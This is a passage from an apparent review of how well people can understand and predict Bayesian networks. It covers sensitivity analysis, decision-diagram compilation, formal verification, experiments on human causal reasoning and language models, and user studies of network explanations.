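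The theorem implies that entries near zero or one need the most care. Changing 0.50 to 0.51 raises the odds by 4 percent, while changing 0.01 to 0.02 slightly more than doubles them. Posteriors near zero or one, by contrast, hardly move. If a diagnosis has a posterior of 0.9 and we want it to stay between 0.85 and 0.95, an entry of 0.50 can take any value from 0.39 to 0.61, but an entry of 0.01 is only guaranteed to be safe between about 0.006 and 0.016. For a posterior of 0.6 with the same margin of 0.05, the range for the entry of 0.50 narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55. Chan and Darwiche thought this explained why networks had seemed robust in earlier experiments, which involved diagnoses with posteriors of 0.9 or more.

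A person can apply the theorem without doing any inference or even seeing the network. If we raise the prior for tampering to 0.036, the posterior for a fire, previously 0.029, must lie between 0.016 and 0.053. The exact value is 0.021. The range is rather wide, but calculating it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

The method described so far changes one entry at a time, but an expert who is unsure of one entry is probably unsure of many. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) extends the method to several entries at once, in one table or in more than one. Its algorithm looks for the combination of changes that corrects a posterior while disturbing the rest of the distribution as little as possible.

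### Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram

Many people use a network only to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. They enter the findings and say yes if one posterior reaches a threshold. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) converts such a network into a diagram that gives exactly the same decisions without any probabilities.

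Their small example is a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions. It has four yes-or-no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. The prior probability of admission is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50. A full decision tree would need 15 questions to cover the 16 kinds of applicant, but many branches lead to the same remaining decision. For example, only grades matter for an applicant who has work experience and has applied before, or for a first-time applicant who has passed the exam but has no work experience. Merging all such branches leaves six questions.

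We can then describe the whole classifier in a sentence. It admits anyone with at least three of the four features, and anyone with only work experience and good grades. Nobody could see this rule from the nine numbers in the tables, but anyone who knows it can predict every decision immediately. Here, compilation has turned a decomposable model into a simulatable one.

The compiler works in much the same way on larger models, adding one feature at a time and then merging the branches whose remaining classifiers make identical decisions. For naive Bayes with n true-or-false features, the number of nodes grows at worst in proportion to 2^(n/2), compared with 2ⁿ possible cases. For tree-shaped networks with hidden variables between the class and the features, the proven limit is 2^(3n/4).

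Both limits are exponential, and Shih and colleagues proved that compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and each feature adds a whole number to the log-odds if it is present and subtracts the same number if it is absent. The total can be zero only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known hard problem, but anyone who had the diagram could solve it quickly by counting the inputs classified as positive.

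A more realistic example predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The diagram has 630 nodes and covers all 65,536 possible voting records. Software can count the records that the classifier labels Republican (exactly 32,256) and find the minimal sets of votes that settle the decision regardless of the other votes. The shortest contain nine votes. A person could follow a single record through the diagram in at most 16 steps, but there is no short rule like the one for admissions, because there are 506 minimal sets.

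Compilation also allows sensitivity analysis that covers every case at once. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) uses diagrams to test whether two naive Bayes classifiers always agree, and to find how far a probability table can change before any decision changes. In the admissions example, the cases closest to the decision threshold are an applicant who lacks only good grades, with a posterior of 0.564, and a first-time applicant with good grades and nothing else, with a posterior of 0.293. These two posteriors imply that the prior could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.51 without changing the decision for any applicant.

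### Checking monotonicity

Experts often know which way a network's answers should move when the evidence changes. For example, more severe symptoms should never make a severe disease less likely, and a better credit record should never turn an approved loan into a refused one. A network that meets such requirements is called *monotone*.

If the decisions are already compiled into a diagram with true-or-false features, software can check this in time proportional to the square of the diagram's size. The voting classifier fails the check without being faulty. In naive Bayes, a yes vote on a given bill always pushes towards the same party, so the failure means only that for some bills that party is the Democrats.

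Without a diagram, checking whether a network is monotone can be much harder than inference. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2012) proves that the problem is coNP^PP-complete. Two sets of findings that break the rule are enough to show that a network isn't monotone, but there are exponentially many pairs to search, and testing each pair requires inference, which may be intractable. Inference is tractable in a *polytree*, a network whose links form no loops, as long as the tables are small, but checking monotonicity is still coNP-complete. Software that can answer every query quickly may therefore have no quick way to verify a statement about all the answers.

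van der Gaag and colleagues got around this with the plus and minus signs of qualitative probabilistic networks. If a test result has a positive overall sign for the disease, the network is monotone in that result. If the sign is a question mark, the network may or may not be. They tried this on a network for staging cancer of the oesophagus, which doctors at the Netherlands Cancer Institute had helped to build. It classified about 85 percent of 156 patients correctly but did badly on one particular group. The doctors expected it to be monotone in 21 of its 23 test results, and the signs confirmed this for 19. When the researchers looked at the other two, they found that the network really did break the rule, and that this explained the errors in that group of patients.

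This is probably the best evidence that formal checks can make up for people's inability to simulate a network. The doctors couldn't have found the fault by calculating posteriors by hand, and the accuracy figure showed only that something was wrong. However, the method carries signs backwards from test results to the disease, and Carter later showed that this is valid only for true-or-false variables. The researchers had first reduced the network to such variables, so the 19 confirmations hold for the simplified version but not necessarily for the original.

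### Checking rules with a logic solver

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2019), in *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs*, gave another compilation algorithm, with guarantees on its running time and output size. Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, use it as a first step. They translate the resulting diagram into a logical formula, add the claim that some case breaks a given rule, and pass both to a solver. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample that an expert can examine. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule holds in every case the diagram covers.

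The three largest networks in their speed test gave these results:

| Nodes in the network | Levels in the diagram | Nodes in the diagram | Time to compile | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 41 | 4.5 s | 0.02 s |
| 37 | 12 | 142 | 220 s | 6.6 s |
| 76 | 17 | 260 | 280 s | 3.4 s |

Compilation is slow, but users need to do it only once. Each level of a diagram stands for one variable, so the decision in the largest network depended on at most 17 findings. The number of nodes in a network can therefore make such results look more impressive than they are.

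Stepka and colleagues also trained ten networks on about 7,000 credit records, kept another 3,000 for testing accuracy, and checked the networks against 11 rules about which applicants should count as creditworthy. Five of the networks satisfied none of the rules, and the best satisfied seven. This difference did not show up in test accuracy, which was 72.3 percent for the network that satisfied seven rules and 72.4 percent for one that satisfied none. Anyone could have read the graphs and tables of all ten networks, but they would have needed the solver to find out which rules each network satisfied.

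### What queries and proofs leave out

In a network of 20 true-or-false variables, each variable can be observed as true, observed as false or left unobserved, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sets of findings. A computer that answered 1,000 queries a second could get through them in 40 days, but a person who read one answer a second would need 110 years. With 40 variables, even a computer that answered a million queries a second would take about 385,000 years. People can therefore check only a tiny sample of a large network's answers, and they will tend to choose cases they already have in mind.

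Compiled diagrams cover far more, but they also omit information. The admissions diagram covers only the 16 of 81 possible sets of findings in which all four features are known. If the exam result is missing for a first-time applicant with work experience and poor grades, the diagram shows only that the decision depends on the exam, whereas the original network gives a posterior of 0.33 and rejects the applicant. A modeller can add "not observed" as a third value, but this makes the diagram larger. The diagram also does not distinguish an applicant with a posterior of 0.56 from one with 0.997, and it cannot answer queries about variables other than the one it was compiled for.

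Proofs are limited in a different way, because someone has to think of the property first. Muehlhauser's post quotes John Fox, who worked on the safety of medical AI, warning in 1993 that the soundness of formal techniques is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate conditions and hazards. In the credit study, the network that satisfied the most rules was one of three that failed a separate check of whether creditworthiness was monotone in an applicant's assets. The researchers would have missed this if they had checked only the 11 rules.

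Someone can think of a property to check and still specify it incorrectly. The monotonicity check in the credit study compares three imaginary applicants with increasing assets. The published algorithm fixes five of their other features but doesn't require them to match on the remaining five, which include income and age. A failure might therefore be due to a difference in income rather than in assets.

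Nicoletti and colleagues make a similar mistake when they introduce their language. They ask whether a strong letter of recommendation would have a probability of at least 0.7 if able students on difficult courses were more likely to get high grades. But their formula also enters a high grade as a finding. Grade is the only parent of Letter in the graph, so once the grade is known, that change can't affect the answer. The software will evaluate the formula correctly and give no warning, but a person can spot the mistake from the graph without calculating anything.

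## Experiments on how people reason about three to five linked variables

Psychologists have run many experiments on how well people reason about small causal networks. Participants learn a few causal relations and then judge probabilities in their heads. The networks described here have only three to five nodes, so they should be among the easiest for people to simulate.

### The standard design

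Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, taught 112 students at New York University four made-up causal relations from economics, meteorology or sociology. In the economics version, for example, low interest rates cause small trade deficits because cheap borrowing lets businesses invest in better technology and export more. The four relations had this shape:

```
                 +--->  Trade deficits  -------+
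                 |                             v
Interest rates --+                        Job mobility
                 |                             ^
                 +--->  Retirement savings  ---+
```

Each question gave the values of one or two variables and asked for the probability of another, which the student entered on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Every student answered 32 questions. The relations stayed on the screen so the students didn't have to remember them.

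The students saw no numbers, so most of the questions had no single correct answer. Researchers therefore fit a Bayesian network to each person's answers, choosing the parameters that bring its posteriors as close as possible to those answers. They then examine the remaining differences.

If a student knows the interest rate and nothing about job mobility, the Markov condition makes trade deficits irrelevant to retirement savings. If the student's answers about retirement savings still differ between small and normal trade deficits, no network with this graph can match them, whatever its parameters. Psychologists call this a *Markov violation*.

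Explaining away is harder to score because the correct amount depends on the table for the effect, as the two versions of the alarm network showed. If researchers give only a verbal description, they can't be sure that a participant who explains away very little has made a mistake.

### Markov violations

In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) gave people the missing numbers by showing them cases. For each of three small networks, 51 students saw a diagram with arrows and then, one at a time, 32 imaginary patients who had high or low levels of three substances in the body. The students then estimated how many of 20 new patients would have a high level of one substance, and earned eight cents for each correct answer.

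One network was a chain, X → Y → Z, in which each variable had the same value as its parent 75 percent of the time. If Y is high, the probability that X is high is 0.75, whatever Z is. The students' average answer was 0.78 when Z was high but 0.59 when Z was low. They made a similar error when Y was a common cause of X and Z, with averages of 0.77 and 0.65. The error was common, with 44 of the 51 students leaning in the same direction.

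People sometimes respect the Markov condition. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes an experiment with no randomness in which participants put nearly all the weight on the middle variable of a chain, as they should. But the paper also cites a 2014 review in which Rottman and Hastie concluded that people reliably violate the condition when the relations are uncertain and concern familiar kinds of things.

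### Too little explaining away

The same students also saw a network in which X and Z were independent causes of Y. Each cause was present half the time and, when present, produced Y half the time. Nothing else could produce Y.

| Findings | Correct probability that X is high | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Y high | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Y high, Z high | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Y high, Z low | 1.00 | 0.69 |

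The students should have lowered their estimate of the probability of X when they learned that Z was high, but they raised it. For the last row, they could have answered 1 without arithmetic, because none of the 32 patients had a high level of Y with low levels of both X and Z.

People did somewhat better when the variables were numbers from 0 to 100. With Y held fixed, a rise of 10 points in Z should have lowered the estimate of X by 8 points, but the median student lowered it by 4.4.

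Derringer and Rottman (2018), in *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, summarize two experiments by Rottman and Hastie (2016). The probability of one cause should have differed by 0.40 in one experiment and 0.67 in the other, depending on whether the other cause was present. Participants' answers differed by an average of −0.01 and 0.17. In Derringer and Rottman's own study, 230 people online learned about the features of imaginary microbes entirely from cases. In one network with two rare causes, the correct probability of one cause given the effect and the other cause was 0.17, but the average answer was 0.66. Participants had little evidence for this answer, because only six of the 57 cases bore directly on the question.

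### An experiment with the numbers on the screen

In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can at least get the direction right when they can see the numbers. In the scenario, three kinds of mosquito, called Reb, Mar and Murb, spread an imaginary disease, Ling fever. For each kind, a person has a 70 percent chance of being bitten by an infected mosquito. A Reb bite causes the fever 90 percent of the time, a Mar bite 50 percent and a Murb bite 10 percent. Nothing else causes it. A purple rash appears in 90 percent of people with the fever and 10 percent of people without it.

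The researchers analysed answers from 37 people. In each question, participants were given a finding about a patient's fever or rash, then learned whether one kind of mosquito had bitten the patient, and judged whether this made a bite from another kind more likely, less likely or neither. If a patient has the fever and the bites combine as a noisy-OR, the probability of a Reb bite is 0.847, and learning of a Mar bite lowers it to 0.806.

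The table averages over questions about Reb and Mar. Someone who guessed would be right a third of the time.

| First finding | Other mosquito | Correct change, in points | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Bit | −3.9 | 35% |
| Fever | Did not bite | +16.1 | 66% |
| Rash | Bit | −4.6 | 38% |
| Rash | Did not bite | +11.0 | 57% |
| No rash | Bit | +4.1 | 7% |
| No rash | Did not bite | −3.9 | 27% |
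| No fever | Bit | 0 | 50% |
| No fever | Did not bite | 0 | 43% |

In the two cases of explaining away, where the patient has the fever or the rash and the other mosquito did bite, people did no better than chance. Most of those who got it wrong said that nothing changed. Cruz and colleagues suggest that people may not register changes of under about 10 points. That can't explain the fifth row, where the change is just as small but more than half of the answers were in the wrong direction. A patient without the rash probably doesn't have the fever, but a bite makes the fever more likely, and so makes the other bite more likely too. The researchers suspect that people have trouble with evidence that counts against negative evidence, much as they have trouble with double negatives.

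### What participants were told

Most research on these errors has used verbal descriptions. In 2015, Rottman and Hastie knew of only one earlier experiment that tested for Markov violations after participants saw all three variables vary together. A sentence such as "X causes Y, which causes Z" doesn't clearly rule out a direct effect of X on Z, so some apparent errors may come from reasonable readings of a vague description.

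Causal descriptions might encourage the errors. Derringer and Rottman report that in a 2017 experiment by Rehder and Waldmann, people who learned only from data made smaller errors than people who read a description of the causes, with or without the data. This would count against the idea that a readable graph helps people predict a network's answers. But the evidence is mixed, because participants in Derringer and Rottman's own study learned only from data and still made both errors.

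Even Cruz and colleagues didn't show people a full conditional probability table. Participants knew how often each bite caused the fever on its own, but not how the bites combined. None of the experiments described here gave people a complete set of tables, a pencil and plenty of time, which is closer to what Lipton's definition of simulatability allows. The experiments therefore measure how well people can judge a posterior in their heads, which is probably what most people do when they look at a graph. They can't show whether people can calculate one for a small network.

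### The mutation sampler

Davis and Rehder (2020), in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, propose that people reason about a network by imagining a few concrete cases. Their *mutation sampler* is a form of MCMC that stops very early:

1. Start from a *prototype*, a state that fits all the causal relations. If every relation is positive, the prototypes are the state with everything present and the state with everything absent.
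2. Pick one variable at random and imagine the same state with that variable changed.
3. Move to the new state if it is at least as probable as the old one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise count the old state again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times. Among the imagined states that match the findings, the proportion in which the queried variable is present is the answer.

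With enough steps, this method gives the correct posterior. With only a few, it counts the prototypes too often.

We can work this out for Rottman and Hastie's chain. In their 32 cases, the states in which all three variables are high, or all three are low, appear nine times each. A state in which only one of the two links disagrees appears three times, and one in which both disagree appears once. Suppose the sampler starts with all three high and considers changing Z. The new state is a third as probable, so the sampler accepts the change one time in three. If it considers changing Y instead, it accepts one time in nine. Counting the expected visits to each state, with both prototypes equally likely as starting points, gives these probabilities that Z is high when Y is high:

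| States counted | X high | X low |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.750 |
| 12 | 0.795 | 0.750 |
| 32 | 0.767 | 0.750 |
| No limit | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The sampler produces a Markov violation that shrinks as it takes more steps. In this table the error is all on one side, whereas the students' largest error was their low answer of 0.59 when the two known variables disagreed. A further rule in the model helps explain that low answer. The model gives 50 percent when a run contains no state that matches the findings. This happens often in short runs, especially for unusual combinations such as Y high and X low, so the rule lowers those answers the most.

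Weak explaining away has the same source. One prototype has the effect and both causes present, and counting it too often makes the causes seem to occur together. Davis and Rehder found that their model consistently fitted judgments from more than 1,700 participants better than ordinary networks did.

### Making the violations disappear

Rehder's 2025 experiment tested an unusual prediction of this model. Half of the 112 students learned that all four relations were positive. For the other half, one of the two relations leading into the last variable was negative (for example, high retirement savings prevented high job mobility). Interest rates then raise job mobility along one path and lower it along the other, so no state fits all four relations. With no prototype to start from, the sampler should start anywhere, and its errors should no longer be biased in one direction.

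In the all-positive group, the students' probability for one middle variable was on average 9.6 points higher when the other was present than when it was absent, although the two probabilities should have been equal. In each of the two groups with a negative relation, the average difference was only 2.5 points in size and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. There may still be a small difference in those groups, because each had fewer than 30 students and the data favoured no difference over some difference by a factor of only about three.

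It isn't clear that these students reasoned better overall. The best-fitting version of the sampler correlated at about 0.72 with their answers, compared with 0.82 in the all-positive group. After allowing for the sampler's extra parameter, an ordinary network fitted their answers slightly better, because a sampler without prototypes is a rougher version of the network.

People would also produce these results if they followed a simpler habit of combining the signs of the paths between two variables, much as in a qualitative probabilistic network, without checking whether the Markov condition blocks any of them. When all four relations are positive, both paths between the middle variables are positive. When one relation is negative, the path through interest rates is positive and the path through job mobility is negative, so they tend to cancel. This habit also fits an earlier experiment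 by Rehder, in which a common cause had one positive and one negative effect and the violations of the Markov condition turned negative.

The sampler doesn't easily explain the results of experiments on time pressure. If people make errors because they imagine too few cases, hurrying them should make the errors worse. But Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023) point out in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning* that time pressure reduces overall accuracy without changing the size of Markov violations. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no broadly accepted explanation for all the patterns.

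### Reasonable doubts about the model

Marchant and colleagues argue that many of these answers may not be mistakes. The Markov condition holds for someone who is certain that the stated model is right, but a participant might reasonably suspect that the experimenter is wrong, or that a relation holds in only some economies.

Suppose someone gives the chain model a probability of 0.59, and otherwise thinks the variables are unrelated and each is high half the time. If X and Y are both high, this counts in favour of the chain and raises its probability to 0.68. If Y is high and X is low, the probability of the chain falls to 0.42. The probability that Z is high is then

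0.68 × 0.75 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.67 when X is high

0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.60 when X is low

X now matters even though Y is known, because X is evidence about whether the links exist.

A trust level of 0.59 best fitted the answers in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024), an experiment with chains, common causes and common effects. The model with doubt fitted 40 of the 43 participants better than the ordinary network did. It also explains why people's answers tend to be too close to 50 percent. But 0.59 is a low level of trust in something an experimenter has just told you, and Marchant and colleagues concede that inattention and random answers may have lowered it.

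Other evidence suggests that people add their own beliefs to the stated model. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and Sloman in which a cause had two effects. When both effects worked through the same mechanism, as when strong sunlight makes people wear both sunglasses and long sleeves, learning that one effect was absent lowered the average judgment of the other from 75.8 to 66.5. When the mechanisms differed, because people wore long sleeves to protect against malaria, the average judgment fell only from 75.1 to 72.0.

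Doubt accounts less well for weak explaining away. In Rottman and Hastie's common-effect network, the same level of doubt would reduce the correct difference of 0.40 to about 0.14, but their students showed no difference. In the data that Marchant and colleagues used, people's judgments even differed in the wrong direction, which their model doesn't predict.

This reply may show that people are more rational than they seem, but it doesn't make a network's output easier for them to predict. The software calculates as if its graph and tables were certainly right, so someone who answers 0.60 because of sensible doubts is still wrong about the network's output, which is 0.75. People might do better if researchers asked them to set their doubts aside and predict that output. In these experiments, researchers asked about economies, diseases and patients instead, so the results may underestimate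 how well people can predict what a network will calculate.

Doubt about the model also cannot fully explain people's answers, which vary too much. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, told participants how often the variables in a three-node network occurred and how often the cause produced each effect. They then asked each of six questions in about 20 equivalent forms, varying the subject matter and swapping the two effects. Two answers by the same person to equivalent questions differed by an average of 11 to 14 points, more than the average Markov violation in Rehder's experiment. Many answers were exactly 50 percent, especially when the findings given in a question conflicted.

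### Language models on the same task

If the descriptions were too vague, any reasoner given the same words should struggle. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the descriptions and questions that 48 students had answered in Rehder and Waldmann's 2017 experiment. The descriptions presented two independent causes of a common effect, and neither the students nor the models were given any probabilities.

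GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the reverse, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present. They also treated the independent causes as linked, more than the students did. When the researchers fitted a network to each set of answers, its predictions correlated with the answers at 0.88 for GPT-4o, 0.89 for Claude and 0.78 for the students. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

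The results for GPT-4o and Claude suggest that the description contains enough information for a fairly consistent set of answers, so at least some of the difficulty lies with people. The comparison is slightly unfair to the students, because their slider started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle. The language models also seem to have used what they knew about economics, weather and society. The fitted strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 on average for every language model, but by only 0.12 for the students, who kept closer to the description.

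## User studies of Bayesian network displays and explanations

Programs such as Netica and GeNIe draw a Bayesian network as a graph with a small bar chart in each node. The bars change when the user enters a finding, but the display doesn't show why. In the three-node alarm network, an operator would see the bar for a fault grow from 0.10 to 0.505 when the alarm rings, and shrink to 0.109 after news of a surge.

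Researchers have tried to fill this gap with colours, animations and written explanations. Few have tested these on people, and most of those tests asked participants how well they thought they understood, without checking whether they did.

### Measuring simulatability

We can measure simulatability by asking people to predict a model's output and comparing their answers with the software's. For example, we could show someone the alarm network with its tables, tell them the alarm rang and there was a surge, and ask for the probability of a fault. An answer of 0.15 would be close, while 0.50 would suggest that they had ignored the surge. An easier version, like the questions about mosquito bites in the previous section, asks only whether the surge raises the probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

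To test whether people have learned how the model behaves, we have to ask about a case that the explanation on the screen doesn't cover. Someone who reads that the surge lowered the probability of a fault by 40 points can repeat this, but may not know what would happen with a different set of findings. People may also be able to answer from what they already know about the subject. For example, most people know that smoking makes lung cancer more likely without having seen a network.

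Ratings are easier to collect. Participants read an explanation and rate how far they agree that it was clear or helpful. These ratings are useful because people are unlikely to use software that confuses them. But a clear explanation can still be of little use for prediction. "The alarm probably rang because of the surge" is easy to understand, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the probability of a fault is now 0.109 or 0.30.

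A single experiment can measure both how well people perform and what they report about their experience. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of explanations for Bayesian optimisation (a method of searching for good settings by trial and error), measured performance separately from perceived understanding, trust and perceived effort. For Bayesian networks, the most informative study of this kind is *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025).

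### Explaining what each finding contributes

Nyberg and colleagues define a finding's contribution as the difference it makes to the probability of a target variable, given all the other findings. In the alarm network, suppose the target is a fault and the findings are the alarm and the surge. Given both findings, the probability of a fault is 0.109. Without the surge it would be 0.505, so the surge contributes −39.6 percentage points. Without the alarm it would be 0.10, so the alarm contributes only +0.9 points.

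These two numbers don't add up to the combined effect of the findings, which is also +0.9 points. They make the alarm look almost irrelevant, although it would have contributed 40.5 points if nobody had known about the surge. So when findings interact like this, the explanations first give a finding's contribution without the others, then describe how the others change the situation, and finally give its contribution with them.

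The experiment used two small networks of true-or-false variables on invented subjects. One was about Dermascare, a fictitious skin condition:

```
Ice cream  <---  Beach  --->  Sunscreen
                   |              |
                   v              |
              Dermascare  <-------+
               |      |
               v      v
         Bruising    Peeling  <---  Mutation
```

Participants learned that a person had used the sunscreen, had inherited the mutation, had persistent peeling and had no visible bruising. In the paper's worked example, the sunscreen finding raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 points, which is the net effect of two paths. Sunscreen users are 51 points more likely to have visited the beach, and beach visitors are more likely to have Dermascare, so this path adds 32 points. The direct arrow from Sunscreen to Dermascare subtracts 4 points.

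The sunscreen itself is therefore mildly protective, even though learning that someone used it makes the disease much more likely. As with the hot machine and its fan, the graph alone doesn't show which path is stronger. In the verbal explanation, the path through the beach "greatly increases" the probability, the direct connection "slightly reduces" it, and the finding overall "moderately increases" it. The boundary between a great and a moderate increase happens to fall between 32 and 28 points, so the words make two similar numbers look rather different.

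The researchers also presented nearly the same information visually. They coloured each finding and arrow by the size and direction of its contribution, faded the parts of the network that made little difference, and animated the paths one after another.

### What the explanations helped people answer

The researchers recruited people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone began with a tutorial on a network about a car battery and had to get at least half of its questions right. The main study had 124 participants, and another 55 people failed the tutorial, ran out of time or dropped out. Nearly half of the 124 had no experience with Bayesian networks. All participants earned 25 pence for each correct answer.

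The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive written explanations, visual explanations, both or neither, with 30 to 32 people in each group. To stop people from relying on common sense, they made two versions of each network, with the same graph but different probability tables and different correct answers. For example, the path through the beach mattered more than the direct arrow in one version of the Dermascare network, and less in the other.

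The 40 questions included 11 on the effects of findings, seven on common effects and six on paths. On all three types, each group with explanations did better than the group without. The average gain ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 marks per question, where a correct answer earned one mark. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were with explanations than without.

| Type of question | Written | Visual | Both |
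|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Common effect | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Path | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

These effects are large. Multiplying the odds by 5.2 would raise a 40 percent chance of answering a common-effect question correctly to about 78 percent.

It is less clear that either format is better than the other. The group given both formats did better than the visual group on questions about findings. The paper also reports that this group did better than the written group on path questions, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.075 for this difference, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The written group had an advantage because the questions used the same phrases as the explanations. The visual group also happened to score worst on a test of spatial reasoning.

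Three other questions about paths required a further inference. One was what would happen to the probability of Dermascare if participants also learned that the person had eaten ice cream. The explanation described how a visit to the beach affects Dermascare, but participants had to work out that eating ice cream makes a visit more likely. On these questions, no type of explanation produced a detectable gain.

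This result bears most directly on simulatability, because participants could find the answers to most of the other questions in the explanations. For example, one question asked which finding would most increase the probability of Dermascare, and the written explanation listed the findings in order of their contributions. The gains on those questions show that people could find and understand the information in the explanations, which is useful, but not that they could predict anything new. Nyberg and colleagues blame the limited training for the result, but a test with three questions and about 31 people per group could also easily miss a modest improvement.

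Participants in this experiment also couldn't enter or remove findings or look at the conditional probability tables. In normal software, someone who wants to know how much the sunscreen matters can remove that finding and watch the bars move. The comparison group, which had no explanations either, had little basis for judging whether an effect was great, moderate or slight. The explanations might therefore offer smaller gains over standard software, especially on questions about single findings. Questions about paths are harder to answer by experimenting, because removing a finding removes its effect along every path at once.

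The researchers acknowledge two more limits. The study used explanations written by hand from templates, because the software to generate them wasn't finished. The method also scales poorly, because it explains every arrow on a path and describes separate imaginary situations for findings that interact. The researchers consider it suitable only for small networks, such as those used in teaching.

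### How programs choose what to explain

In a larger network, a program has to leave most of the calculation out of its explanation. *Support graphs*, introduced by Timmer and colleagues, do this by working outwards from the target, the variable the user wants to know about. *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (Butz, 2024) describes them as using only the target's parents, its children and its children's other parents as the immediate reasons for a conclusion. Once we know the values of all these variables, nothing else in the network can change the target's probability.

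In the five-node alarm network, with a fault as the target, the immediate reasons can involve Smoke, Alarm and Surge. They can't involve Call, because it supports a conclusion about the fault only through the alarm. If the operator has seen smoke and knows that someone called the engineer, there are two chains of reasoning, one from the smoke to the fault and the other from the call to the alarm to the fault. A second phase turns such chains into arguments, which the user sees as a tree.

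*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical test for whether a program should present two chains of reasoning separately or together. A *factor argument* is a route, or several joined routes, by which findings affect the target. Its effect is the factor by which it multiplies the target's odds. The test is whether two arguments are independent, meaning that multiplying their separate effects gives the same result as considering them together.

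Their example has three variables. A and B are each true with probability 0.5, and C is true only if both are. The prior odds of C are 1 to 3. Learning that A is true multiplies these odds by 3, which gives C a probability of 0.5, and learning B instead would do the same. Learning both makes C certain, but a program that treated them as separate arguments would multiply the odds by 9 and get a probability of 0.75. The program therefore has to present A and B together, as one argument with two premises. This problem doesn't arise in naive Bayes, where the likelihood ratios always multiply, so each finding can have its own argument.

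The full procedure has four steps:

1. List the paths from each finding to the target.
2. Test combinations of paths, and join those whose combined effect differs from the product of their separate effects by more than a chosen threshold.
3. Discard any argument that is part of a larger one.
4. Rank the rest by how much they change the log-odds of the target, and show the user the strongest few.

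A template then turns each argument into sentences. Suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray but doesn't have tuberculosis. In Asia, a well-known teaching network, the X-ray depends on a node that is true if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. The explanation first states that the X-ray makes this node "strongly more likely" to be true. It then states that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer strongly more likely.

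The adverbs are rather coarse. "Strongly" covers any change of between 1 and 10 in the log-odds. With natural logarithms, that includes both a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.03 and a rise from 0.01 to 0.99. A reader who knows only that a disease became strongly more likely can't tell whether the patient probably has it.

The underlying numbers are approximate as well. Sevilla and colleagues estimated posteriors by multiplying the effects of the arguments, and compared these estimates with the results of belief propagation in 200 random queries on each of seven networks. The average error ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 across networks. The estimates put the queries in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of at least 0.92, but the method tended to overstate the strength of arguments. Because the number of paths grows very quickly, the researchers recommend the method for networks of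 around 20 nodes with a treewidth of about 2.

*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) compares two methods that select different material to explain why a patient in the Asia network is short of breath. The *most probable explanation* is the most probable combination of values for all the unobserved variables. In this example, the patient is a smoker with bronchitis, but the explanation must also include values for the X-ray and a recent trip to Asia, which seem irrelevant. The *most relevant explanation* is the combination that best accounts for the finding, however few variables it contains. Here it is bronchitis alone, which makes shortness of breath about six times as probable as it is without bronchitis. Both explanations follow correctly from the same probability tables, but a patient who heard only the second wouldn't learn that smoking was relevant.

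Butz developed a method that puts the most probable explanation into words, adding the variable with the strongest dependence at each step. In the story it produces for a small diabetes network, a recent meal explains the patient's high blood sugar, the patient likely doesn't have diabetes, and the cells that produce insulin are very likely working well. The probabilities of these steps are 0.919, 0.731 and 0.827. Their product, the probability that the whole story is true, is only about 0.56, but the text mentions only the individual steps. If a user disagrees with a step, the program builds an alternative story from that point.

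All these methods rest on their designers' ideas of what makes a good explanation. In *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, Tesic and Hahn instead studied the explanations people give, because researchers are quite unsure what machine explanations should look like.

### What people preferred

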